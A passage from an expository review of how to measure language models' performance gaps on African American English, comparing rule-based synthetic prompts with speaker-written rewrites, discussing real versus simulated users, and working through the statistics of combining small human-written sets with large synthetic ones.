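Lin and colleagues had a more independent reference, because AAE speakers wrote it without seeing any synthetic AAE. They used Multi-VALUE's rules to add AAE features to ReDial's SAE prompts at densities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They then ran five models on these prompts and compared the performance losses with those on the speakers' rewrites.

The losses on the rule-based prompts generally grew with the density. Even at the highest density, they were usually far smaller than the losses on the speaker rewrites, although one model, Phi-3-Mini, lost more on the rule-based prompts. Lin and colleagues published these results only as a chart, so the ratio of the gaps and a tau for the five models can't be calculated exactly.

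The rule-based results are therefore not a "lower bound" for four of the five models. A buyer who treated them as a worst case would have been too optimistic about GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-3-Medium.

The growth with density is some evidence that AAE grammar itself causes errors. But a prompt with more changes is also more likely to contain an incorrect one, so mistakes in the rule-based rewrites would produce the same pattern. If those mistakes contributed, well-formed AAE grammar has an even smaller effect than the chart suggests and explains even less of the loss on the speakers' prompts.

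The total gap also hides large differences in where the models failed. The table gives the net number of pairs each model lost on the speaker rewrites, calculated from its scores on each benchmark. A negative number means the model did better in AAE.

| Model | Programming (314) | Logic (362) | Math (300) | Planning (240) | All (1,216) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 1 | 113 | 141 |
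| GPT-4 | 6 | 17 | 38 | 20 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | −4 | 67 | 17 | 87 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 35 | 11 | 23 | 3 | 72 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 41 | 29 | −9 | −5 | 56 |

Most of the pairs GPT-4o lost were on planning. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost the most on math, and the two Phi models lost the most on programming. A synthetic set could match a model's total without reproducing its losses on the task it has trouble with. For example, GPT-4o might lose 141 pairs on a synthetic set because the rewrites broke the grammar of the logic problems.

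The table may also partly explain Phi-3-Mini's results. On the speaker rewrites, it lost 70 pairs in programming and logic but gained 14 in math and planning. Its total gap is small partly because something in the speakers' wording helped it, perhaps the reworded instructions, and a rule that only changes grammar wouldn't provide that help. Odd grammar may also cause more errors in a model this small. Separate rule-based results for each task would show which explanation is better.

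### Words that go with GPT-4o's losses

Lin and colleagues also looked for wording that could explain the difference between rule-based and speaker-written prompts. They found the words and symbols that best distinguish the AAE half of ReDial from the SAE half. The top five were the apostrophe, *up*, *in*, *gon* and *gotta*. They counted these in each prompt and compared the counts with GPT-4o's change in performance.

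The correlation was −0.318, so prompts with more of these features tended to have larger losses. For a list of 12 well-known features, such as *ain't*, *finna* and *done*, the correlation was weaker, at −0.256. Lin and colleagues conclude that rules based on well-known features miss some of the wording that matters.

The conclusion is plausible, but these two correlations support it only weakly. Squaring them suggests that the first set of features accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ranks and the second for about 7%. The sets also share the apostrophe, *gon* and *gotta*. Lin and colleagues don't report whether the difference between the correlations is larger than expected by chance.

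The type of task could also produce much of the correlation. In the AAE version of the fishing problem, *gotta* appears seven times, including in each of the six rules about the order of the steps. Other planning problems have similar lists. If their writers did the same, *gotta* would be common in the prompts where GPT-4o lost 113 pairs, even if the word did no harm. Calculating the correlations separately for each task would remove this problem without new data.

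### Why the two tests disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how independent the reference set is. Even ReDial isn't fully independent, since its writers were editing SAE text. *MD3* (2023) shows another way to build a reference. It contains several thousand dialogues by English speakers in India, Nigeria and the United States. The participants had information to share with each other, so the aim of each dialogue is known, but no source text supplied the wording.

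Vocabulary and phrasing are the main things that ReDial's writers could change but the rules couldn't. There is some evidence that synthetic text predicts better when it includes changes to vocabulary. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) created artificial relatives of well-supported languages by changing sounds, word endings and vocabulary by controlled amounts. They measured how performance fell as the distance from the original language grew, then estimated the distances of real related languages and found that performance on those followed the same trends. However, matching a trend across languages is easier than predicting one model's gap on one dialect. Two dialects of English also differ less than many related languages do, so their gaps are harder to distinguish from noise.

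The tasks also differ. CoQA's questions are short, so one dropped verb changes a large part of a question. Ziems and colleagues also found that an error on one question could cause errors on later questions in the same conversation, including unchanged ones. ReDial's prompts are longer and repeat much of their information, which may make a single grammatical change less harmful. But they include instructions that speakers could reword, and GPT-4o's loss on planning may depend on that rewording.

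The error can also depend on the difficulty of the task. In a test of customer service agents, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares customers played by language models with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single ratio can correct the error. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of AAE and Indian English.

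*Model generation* is another possible explanation. BERT and RoBERTa were trained for the task on standard questions, and small changes in form caused errors. When a yes/no question was missing its "did" or "is", they sometimes answered with a noun phrase. Chatbots were trained on far more varied English, so they may handle missing verbs well but still make mistakes on unfamiliar phrasing. This doesn't explain the Phi-3-Mini result, but it would explain why the rules produced large gaps in older models and small ones in newer models. It also fits the results of *Trans-EnV*, described earlier, in which six recent models lost at most 1.8 points on exam questions with AAE grammar.

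*Meaning errors* could bias the comparison in either direction. A rewrite that changes what a prompt asks for widens the synthetic gap if a rule produced it, and the speakers' gap if a speaker wrote it. As calculated earlier, changed answers in 3% of pairs could widen a strong model's gap by as much as 2.6 points, which is a large part of most gaps in ReDial but a small part of GPT-4o's. Neither team had readers answer the rewritten prompts without seeing the originals, so nobody knows how many such errors each set contains.

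ReDial's gaps may also be larger than everyday AAE alone would produce, because of the possible exaggeration and the casual style discussed earlier. If so, the rules could underestimate the gap on ReDial but still reasonably estimate the effect of AAE grammar. Lin and colleagues' comparison shows that the two gaps differ, but not how much of the difference a typical AAE speaker would experience.

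### An experiment that would separate the causes

Tuncer and colleagues dealt with a similar mix of causes by starting with a stock voice, then imitating the real speaker, then adding the sound of the original recording, and measuring agreement at each step. A dialect test could use six versions of the same prompts, moving in steps from SAE to a speaker's own wording.

| Version | How to make it | What changes from the version before |
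|---|---|---|
| 1. SAE original | Take it from an existing test | |
| 2. Rule-based rewrite | Run Multi-VALUE | Adds AAE grammar and the rules' mistakes |
| 3. Corrected rewrite | An AAE speaker corrects version 2 | Removes the mistakes |
| 4. Speaker rewrite, SAE instructions | A speaker rewords only the problem | Adds vocabulary and phrasing |
| 5. Full speaker rewrite | A speaker also rewords the instructions | Adds casual instructions |
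| 6. Speaker's own wording | A speaker writes from a list of facts | Removes the influence of the SAE text |

Ziems and colleagues compared versions 2 and 3. Lin and colleagues compared versions 2 and 5, so their result combines the effects of all the differences between those versions. If the gap is similar in versions 2 and 3 but jumps in version 4, vocabulary and phrasing caused the jump, and the agreement in Multi-VALUE's test came largely from its reference set. If the gap jumps in version 5 instead, the models have more trouble with the instructions than with the problems.

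For each problem, different speakers should write versions 3, 4 and 6, because someone who has just corrected a program's sentence will probably reuse parts of it. The same person can write versions 4 and 5, since only the instructions should differ. Otherwise, no one should write two versions of the same problem. Each writer should still work on every version across the problems, so that the tester can separate the writers' habits from the effects of the versions. Every version also needs the blind check for meaning, and the tester should report the gaps with and without the pairs that fail it.

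To separate the effects of task and model, the tester would run at least five models of different ages on both short questions about a passage and longer planning problems. RoBERTa could do only the passage questions, but that is enough to link the new results to the old ones. An easier first step is to run current chatbots on the two versions of CoQA released by Ziems and colleagues. If the ratio for Indian English is still about 1.3, newer models alone can't explain why the rules underestimated the gaps on ReDial.

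*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tests reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, mainly on program-generated AAE. The only human-translated texts available came without prompts, although the reward models were meant to judge answers to prompts. Because the tasks didn't match, a difference between the two sets of results could come from the translation or from the missing prompts. Having speakers rewrite even a few hundred of the same source texts would have avoided this problem.

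The steps between versions may be small, so the experiment needs many prompts. For *n* pairs, with *b* right only in the first version and *c* right only in the second, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √[(*b* + *c*) / *n* − ((*b* − *c*) / *n*)²] / √*n*

If 15% of the prompts change result between two versions and the difference is 5 points, the margin is about 2.2 points with 1,216 prompts and 3.8 points with 400. The larger set could distinguish a 5-point difference from no difference, but not reliably from a 4-point one. Prompts by the same writer tend to resemble each other, which makes the true margin wider.

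The dataset from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* would allow a smaller test without any new writing. Gemini 3 Flash translated each AAE tweet into SAE, then translated the SAE back into AAE to check that the meaning had survived. Each SAE text therefore has two AAE versions, one by a person and one by a model. Running the paper's audit on both would show whether model-written AAE produces the same preference for SAE continuations, in the same models and on the same tweets. Tweets have no correct answers, so this would test whether synthetic text predicts a bias, not an accuracy gap. The model-written version would also have lost any AAE wording that the SAE translation didn't preserve, and synthetic prompts written from SAE have the same limitation.

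## From rewritten test questions to the requests people send

The person who reworded ReDial's fishing problem in African American English (AAE) took the six steps, their times and the question from a benchmark. People who send requests for their own reasons choose what to ask, how much to explain and which English to use. Each of these choices can widen or narrow the dialect gap.

### What a benchmark question lacks

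Lin and colleagues chose ReDial's sources to reflect real applications. For example, they note that programming and similar tasks rank third by frequency in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. This is a good reason to test programming, but the ranking covers users in general, so it doesn't show how often AAE speakers ask for Python functions or whether they use AAE when they do.

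A diary study gives some idea of what else people want. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), 30 African American users of voice technology recorded their experiences over two weeks. When asked what worked badly, seven mentioned sending or dictating messages, while emails, music and particular names were each mentioned by three. One participant suspected that the programmers had entered only "common non-ethnic names". ReDial's writers had to leave names unchanged, so it can reveal trouble with other names only if they were already in its source problems.

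A benchmark question also contains everything needed to answer it. Someone typing on a phone may leave out what seems obvious and add it if the chatbot asks. They can also correct a misunderstanding, which a single-turn test doesn't allow. Suppose a chatbot's first answer is right for 80% of SAE requests and 70% of AAE requests, and one follow-up message fixes half of the failures. The final success rates are then 90% and 85%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 5. But AAE speakers have to send 30 follow-ups per 100 requests instead of 20, and some people will give up first. Of the 22 participants in Mengesha and colleagues' study who explained why they were dissatisfied, seven said they had ended up doing the task by hand.

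### Changing one's English for a machine

ReDial asked writers to reflect the features of their dialect, but many speakers avoid those features when they talk to machines. In the diary study, 28 of the 30 participants said they had changed the way they talk for voice technology. One reported that he speaks clearly and doesn't "use slang words like my regular talk". In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of people's experiences with speech recognition, a participant from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

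*It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* describes similar adjustments by older Black adults who used a voice assistant to look up health information. Code-switching means moving between languages or varieties to suit the situation. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Cunningham and colleagues on the "invisible labor" that AAE speakers do to make language technology understand them. The speakers often had to adapt their speech in advance, which left them frustrated and alienated.

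Mengesha and colleagues recruited people who believed that voice technology made errors because of the way they spoke, so the 28 out of 30 isn't an estimate for AAE speakers in general. They also asked whether people had *ever* changed how they talk, which could include someone who once repeated a name more slowly.

Voice systems also give speakers a stronger reason to adapt than typed chatbots do, because speech recognition can get their words wrong. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which commercial speech recognition had an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. However, a phone's keyboard may change AAE spellings to standard ones before a typed message reaches the chatbot, so some requests may contain less dialect than their writers intended. Black users of AI writing tools in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) described having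 to go back and correct text when the software didn't accept what they meant to write.

The setting probably also affects which variety people type. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety a language model should use in seven situations. The respondents tended to prefer SAE in formal settings, such as email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Many wanted to choose for themselves. These answers concern what the model writes, so they are only indirect evidence about what people type. But someone might well use AAE with a personal assistant and SAE with a bank's chatbot.

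Style-shifting creates a difference between the gap on AAE wording and the gap that AAE speakers experience. Suppose that a chatbot answers 85% of SAE requests and 70% of AAE requests correctly, and that AAE speakers write four fifths of their requests in SAE. Their overall success rate is

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 70% = 82%

This is only 3 points below the rate for people who always write SAE, although a test with AAE prompts would find a gap of 15 points. The 3-point gap shows how much more often AAE speakers currently get a wrong answer. It leaves out the effort of switching to SAE, which people may be doing because the chatbot handles AAE badly. If the chatbot improved, they might use more AAE with it.

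### Where an audit's prompts should come from

Harvey and colleagues argue that the right source of prompts depends on what the tester is auditing. Existing text can be good enough for studying a language model in general. In the study by Hofmann and colleagues described earlier, models read tweets and chose criminal sentences, such as life imprisonment or death, for the people who wrote them. Nobody uses a shopping assistant that way, so we can learn little from the results about the service its customers get. To have ecological validity, an audit of a particular chatbot needs requests that people would plausibly send to it.

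Harvey and colleagues rank three sources of prompts:

1. The best source is the chatbot's own users.
2. If the tester can't reach them, sample prompts published by the chatbot's owner are a reasonable substitute.
3. Existing collections of text written for other purposes will probably not do, especially for conversations with several turns.

They rank sources of dialect wording separately, with speakers first and tested conversion tools second.

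A company can hardly object to a test that uses its own sample prompts, since it recommends asking them. But it presumably advertises questions that its chatbot answers well. Amazon's list of questions that shoppers had asked Rufus is closer to real use, although Amazon still chose which ones to publish.

Harvey and colleagues use Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from the education non-profit Khan Academy, to show how the choice might work. Many of its users are children, so an outside tester may not be able to collect prompts from them directly. Khan Academy has published outlines of prompts it recommends to pupils and a dataset of real pupils' conversations with the chatbot. The outlines are easier to turn into matched pairs, but the conversations would also show what pupils ask without an outline and what they do after an unhelpful reply.

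Real requests often have no answer key, so the tester has to define a good response by what the user is trying to do. For example, a shopping assistant fails if it refuses to answer directly, but a tutor that is supposed to let pupils work out the answer can be right to refuse.

The conclusions an audit can support also depend on how its prompts were written. Harvey and colleagues argue that prompts written by people can provide evidence of bias against Black Americans, while prompts converted by Multi-VALUE only provide evidence of bias against text in AAE. The distinction matters because AAE speakers may style-shift when they write to a chatbot, so it can handle AAE text badly even if most of them never send it any. Harvey and colleagues hope to compare an audit by real users with one based on converted prompts, but they haven't yet. They recommend conversion because collecting prompts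 from users takes time and money that outside auditors often lack.

### Looking for dialect in recorded conversations

Researchers who use recorded chatbot conversations don't have to invent requests. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) uses the PRISM dataset, which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, with an average of 3.4 turns each. The conversations weren't all spontaneous, because participants had to discuss their values in some and a controversial subject in others, but participants could word their messages as they liked.

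Kearney and colleagues followed each conversation with a new question, such as whether a symptom requires a doctor. The question had the same wording every time, so any difference in the answer had to come from the earlier conversation. They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and compared the answers that followed conversations with people of different ethnicities, genders and ages.

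Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on slightly under half of the 102 medical questions. Chance would produce such a difference on about 5% of questions. Both models were generally more likely to tell non-White users to seek medical attention. They also recommended lower starting salaries to these users, although the largest average difference was only a little over $400.

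These results don't measure a dialect gap, because Kearney and colleagues grouped people by ethnicity. Most of the Black participants in PRISM came from Africa, so few of them are likely to speak AAE. The conversations also differ in subject, and some users may have mentioned their ethnicity, so the models could have been reacting to what people said instead of how they said it. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical questions that each model was least certain about, so the share of affected questions would probably be lower in an ordinary set.

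A further experiment could separate wording from content by rewriting the users' messages in SAE, keeping everything else the same, and asking the medical questions again. If the differences between groups remained, the models would be reacting to the content, but if they shrank, the original wording would be part of the cause.

Any study of recorded conversations also has to decide which messages count as AAE, and none of the usual methods is fully reliable. Ethnicity is a poor guide even within the United States. Sandoval and colleagues cite estimates that 80% to 90% of Black Americans speak AAE, but someone who speaks it may not use it in a particular message. Asking people which variety they use is better but has the same limitation.

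Software that searches messages for AAE words or grammar tends to pick out the most obvious cases. A filter that required at least one of De Timmerman and colleagues' five features would discard more than a third of their stretches of recorded speech and make the speakers seem to use more dialect than they do. A sensible approach is to ask users about their own English, keep all their messages, and have an AAE speaker mark the dialect features afterwards.

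### Real customers and simulated ones

Testers increasingly have a language model play the user, so they can test long conversations without recruiting anyone. *Lost in Simulation*, the comparison of simulated and real customers by Seshadri and colleagues mentioned earlier, used tasks from τ-Bench, a test of customer service agents. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If there is no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

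GPT-4o played the agent throughout. It succeeded at a task if it made exactly the right changes to the shop's records and gave the customer all the required information. The team first ran every task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Each human participant did four of these tasks.

Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of AAE speakers aged 55 and over had only 22. Among the American participants, the team kept White people who said their everyday English was mostly SAE and Black people who said theirs was mostly AAE. Nobody had to use a dialect, and the instructions asked participants to "converse as you normally would".

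| Customers | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated by GPT-4o | 50.0% | |
| SAE speakers, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAE speakers, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| SAE speakers, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAE speakers, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The calibration error measures how far the simulated results are from the human ones at each level of difficulty. If *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people at level *i*, *s*ᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level, then

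calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

On average, tests with simulated customers estimated the success rate for SAE speakers almost exactly but overestimated it for AAE speakers by nearly 11 points. A company that tested its agent only with simulated customers would have missed this difference.

The finding that the simulation was worst for AAE and Indian English speakers is less certain. It comes from the younger groups, where the errors for India and Nigeria differ by only 1.3 points. With about 27 conversations per level in each group, chance would produce an error of 4 or 5 points even if the simulated customers were perfect stand-ins. The contrast between all SAE speakers and all AAE speakers is larger and is based on more conversations.

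Some of the calibration error also comes from how the team picked the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33), which would put it in the hardest level with a recorded rate of 0%. We would expect people to do better than that, and the American participants succeeded in 30.8% of conversations at this level. This problem affects all groups of speakers, so it can't explain why AAE speakers had a lower success rate than SAE speakers.

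Dialect may explain some of the 11-point difference between the two groups, but the study can't show how much. The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, they didn't report how many AAE features the participants' messages contained, so the AAE speakers may have written to the agent mostly in SAE. They also excluded Black participants who mostly used SAE, so the effect of dialect can't be separated from that of other differences between Black and White participants.

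The agent chose the right action but got the details wrong in 39.0% of AAE speakers' tasks and 25.2% of SAE speakers' tasks. It could have misunderstood the customer, or the customer could have given it the wrong details. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations with people, they blamed the customer alone in 62% and the agent alone in about a quarter. The participants were following written instructions about a keyboard they didn't own, so some mistakes may come from misreading the task. Someone exchanging their own keyboard would be less likely to forget which switches they wanted.

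The simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. When the team told the model to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAE speakers but rose by 2.4 for SAE speakers. In another experiment, giving the simulated customers names and cities, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyan ones, and the researchers saw no obvious change in the customers' language. Giving a simulated user an identity therefore doesn't guarantee that it will write like the people it represents.

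### Recovering some control

Spontaneous requests have no SAE versions, and writing those versions brings back the translation problems discussed earlier. The tester could instead compare AAE speakers' requests with SAE speakers' requests, but the two groups may also differ in what they want, how well they explain it and how much they know about chatbots.

Comparing groups also takes more data than comparing matched pairs. With success rates around 50%, a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 4,800 conversations in each group. If the result differs between versions in 15% of matched pairs, about 1,440 pairs give the same precision. Several designs keep some of the advantages of matched pairs but are closer to real use.

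*Lost in Simulation* shows the simplest one, giving speakers of different varieties the same task. Its main weakness is that the instructions were paragraphs in SAE, which participants could copy. The tester could instead show them a picture of the order with the items to exchange marked, so that they have to use their own words. Including Black participants who mostly use SAE would help separate dialect from other differences between the groups. An AAE speaker should then mark the dialect features in every message. If the agent fails no more often when messages contain more of these features, the dialect is less likely to be the cause.

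Another option is for the same person to write both versions. Each participant thinks of something they want to know and types it to a chatbot, following instructions that don't mention dialect. They then write the same request to a close friend and to a stranger in an office, in random order. Comparing the messages to the chatbot and the friend shows how far the person shifts towards SAE with a machine. The messages to the friend and the stranger form a pair with the same writer and need, but they will differ in formality as well as dialect, so SAE speakers should do the task too. If the chatbot does 4 points worse on SAE speakers' messages to friends than on their messages to strangers, and 10 points worse for AAE speakers, about 6 of those 10 points are specific to AAE speakers.

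The design closest to actual use starts with people who agree to share their own conversations. Researchers remove private details, then an AAE speaker writes an SAE version of each message that contains dialect, leaving everything else as it was, including typos. Messages without dialect stay in the set. Reporting the share of messages that contain AAE, the gap on those messages and the gap over all messages shows how badly the chatbot handles AAE and how often its users encounter the problem.

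Sharing has to be voluntary, so the people who agree may differ from those who don't. They may also write more formally once they know someone will read their messages. Asking for past conversations avoids the second problem, provided people can look through them and leave some out.

Conversations with several turns are harder to replay, because each message responds to the chatbot's previous answer. If the SAE version of the first message gets a different answer, the user's second message may no longer make sense. The tester can keep the earlier turns fixed and change only the next message. This measures the effect of one message at a time, so it misses misunderstandings that build up over a conversation.

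Recorded conversations may also contain ready-made pairs. A user who gets a poor answer to an AAE request may try again in SAE, leaving two versions of one request by the same person. But people mostly rephrase after a failure, so the second version will tend to look better even if the wording makes no difference. To correct for this, the tester can resend each version several times, always in a new conversation. If the AAE version succeeds in 60% of the new attempts and the SAE version in 65%, most of the apparent benefit of switching was due to chance.

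## Combining a large synthetic set with a small speaker-written one

A tester's budget may cover only a few hundred speaker rewrites, but synthetic prompts cost almost nothing. With so few speaker rewrites, the estimate of the gap on speakers' wording is imprecise. The large synthetic set gives a precise estimate, but of the gap on synthetic wording. Testers can combine the two sets without assuming that the synthetic prompts are realistic. The worked example in this section and the tables calculated from it are illustrative.

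### What 200 pairs can show

Suppose that AAE speakers rewrite 200 SAE prompts, and a model fails 22 of them only in AAE and 8 only in SAE. The gap is (22 − 8) / 200, or 7 points. Its standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value, is the margin of error given earlier without the factor of 1.96:

SE = √(0.15 − 0.0049) / √200 ≈ 2.7 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1.7 to 12.3 points. The true gap could be too small for most users to notice, or larger than GPT-4o's 11.6-point gap on ReDial.

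McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues used for ReDial, checks whether chance could explain such a result. It leaves out the 170 pairs with the same result in both versions. If the wording made no difference, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur only about 1.6% of the time.

If the tester treated the results as scores of 80% and 73% on two unrelated sets of 200 questions, the interval would run from −1.3 to 15.3 points. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question.

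Testing several models makes a false alarm more likely. Lin and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets the strictest limit for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the larger ones. With five models, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 5, or 0.01, so a p-value of 0.016 would no longer count as significant.

Sending each prompt several times is an easy way to gain precision when prompts are scarce. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The gap for each prompt is then the difference between two success rates, and the standard error is calculated from the spread of those differences. Lin and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. This makes results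 easier to reproduce, but Miller advises against using it to reduce noise because it can change the average score.

### Pairs by the same writer

The interval of 1.7 to 12.3 assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. To illustrate, suppose ten people wrote 20 each, and the net losses on their prompts were 5, 4, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1 pairs. The total is still 14, but four writers account for all of the loss. With ten other writers, the gap might have been much smaller or larger.

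*Clustered standard errors* allow for this. In the version that Miller gives for paired differences, the tester adds up the results for each writer before measuring how much they vary:

clustered SE = √[Σ (*T*ᵥ − *n*ᵥ × gap)²] / *n*

Here *T*ᵥ is the net number of pairs lost on writer *v*'s prompts, and *n*ᵥ is the number of pairs from that writer. The result is about 3.5 points instead of 2.7. With so few writers this is still slightly too low, so the usual adjustments raise it to 3.7 and replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26, which gives an interval from −1.5 to 15.5. The tester can no longer rule out a gap of zero, although McNemar's test had seemed to rule it out.

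Corrections this large also occur in real evaluations. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which contains 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Several people's rewrites of the same prompt are related in the same way, so the tester should group them by prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases by resampling whole questions, and *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can resample any kind of group.

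Some sets need grouping by both writer and prompt. A mixed-effects model can include both. It can also include editors, which would matter for a set like ReDial, where the writers edited each other's prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents mixed-effects models as a generalisation of clustered standard errors.

### Adding 2,000 synthetic pairs

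Now suppose that the tester makes synthetic versions of the same 200 prompts and of 2,000 others from the same source. For each shared prompt, let *D* be the gap on the speaker's wording: 1 if the model is right only in SAE, −1 if it is right only in AAE, and 0 otherwise. Let *S* be the same for the synthetic wording. Since *D* = *S* + (*D* − *S*), the speakers' gap is the synthetic gap plus the average difference between the two. The tester can estimate the synthetic gap from the 2,000 extra prompts and the difference from the 200 shared ones:

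corrected gap = average of *S* on the 2,000 + average of (*D* − *S*) on the 200

If the speaker-written gap on the shared prompts is 7 points, and the synthetic gap is 4 points on those prompts and 5 on the extra ones, the corrected gap is 5 + (7 − 4) = 8 points. The estimate rises from 7 to 8 because dialect seems to hurt performance slightly less on the shared prompts than on the rest.

The synthetic prompts can be poor AAE without biasing this estimate. If they make the gap 3 points too small, they should do so on both sets of prompts, and the correction adds the 3 points back. Synthetic rewrites that change the meaning of a request add noise, but the correction also removes their average effect, so the 2,000 extra pairs don't strictly need the blind meaning check. The speaker-written pairs do need it, because any error in them directly affects the result.

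Whether the correction makes the estimate more precise depends on the correlation *r* between *D* and *S*, which is high if the model fails on the same prompts in both wordings. If *D* and *S* have the same variance *v* (0.145 here), then

SE² = *v*/2,000 + 2*v*(1 − *r*)/200

With a correlation of 0.8, adding 2,000 prompts lowers the standard error from 2.7 points to 1.9. With a correlation of 0.2, adding them raises it to 3.5, which makes the estimate less precise. The correlation must be above 0.55 for the added prompts to reduce the standard error.

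A correlation of 0.8 is a lot to expect, because about 24 of the 30 pairs whose result changes in the speakers' wording would have to change in the same direction in the synthetic wording. The published comparisons of rule-based and speaker-written prompts don't include this correlation. Tuncer and colleagues compared how difficult individual sentences were for speech recognition in real and synthetic recordings, and found a correlation of at most 0.65. Even between two synthetic versions of the same sentence from the same generator, the correlation reached only 0.69. These figures describe difficulty, not dialect gaps, but they suggest planning for a correlation of 0.5 or less.

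Averaging several answers per prompt should raise the correlation by removing some of the randomness. The tester should also use the same SAE answers for both gaps, so that a chance failure in SAE affects both equally and cancels in the correction. Sharing these answers also raises the correlation, so a high value isn't proof that the synthetic prompts reproduce the speakers' dialect failures.

### Giving the synthetic prompts less weight

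The estimate above comes from a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight *λ* that limits the influence of poor predictions:

weighted gap = average of *D* on the 200 + *λ* × (average of *S* on the 2,000 − average of *S* on the 200)

A weight of 0 ignores the synthetic prompts, and a weight of 1 gives the corrected gap from before. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out the version for paired differences. When *D* and *S* have equal variances, the best weight is *r* / (1 + *n*/*N*), where *n* is the number of shared prompts and *N* the number of extra ones. The standard error is then

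SE = √(*v*/*n*) × √[1 − *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)]

The table applies these formulas to the example. Its last column shows how many speaker-written pairs would give an equally precise estimate without any synthetic prompts.

| Correlation | SE, weight 1 | Best weight | SE, best weight | SE, weight 0.5 | Equivalent speaker pairs, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.73 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 478 |
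| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 259 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.18 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 208 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 synthetic pairs add as much information as 8 more speaker-written ones, and making more synthetic pairs hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of synthetic pairs would add only as much as increasing the speaker-written pairs from 200 to 267.

The tester has to estimate the best weight from the same 200 pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues' claim that their method always improves on using the expensive measurements alone is proved only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for small samples of normally distributed data, the weighted version helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Dialect gaps are mostly zeros, and pairs by the same writer are related,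 so these limits are only a rough guide.

Mani and colleagues also found that the interval tends to be too narrow when it is calculated from the same data used to choose the weight. To correct this, they split the pairs in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. In a dialect test, each writer's prompts should all go into the same half. It's simpler to fix the weight at 0.5 before seeing any results, which keeps the estimate unbiased and, as the table shows, loses little precision. The interval should still account for prompts being grouped by writer. To do this, the tester can use *D* − *λS* in place of *D* in the clustered formula and add the smaller uncertainty from the 2,000 extra pairs.

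Two recent papers apply the method to model evaluation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses it to combine automatic quality scores with human annotation, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to rank models from human preferences and a model's predictions of them. In both, machine-generated data replace human judgments of answers. In a dialect test, they replace the human wording of a prompt, but the calculation is the same because each synthetic prompt has an SAE source that a speaker could also rewrite.

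### When the correction fails

The 200 shared prompts have to represent the 2,000 extra ones. If speakers had rewritten only ReDial's programming, logic and math prompts, GPT-4o's gap on the speaker-written set would have been 2.9 points. With a synthetic gap of 1 point on every task (illustrative), the corrected estimate would be 1 + (2.9 − 1) = 2.9 points. The interval would be narrow but wrong, because speakers would have rewritten none of the planning problems, which account for most of GPT-4o's overall gap of 11.6 points.

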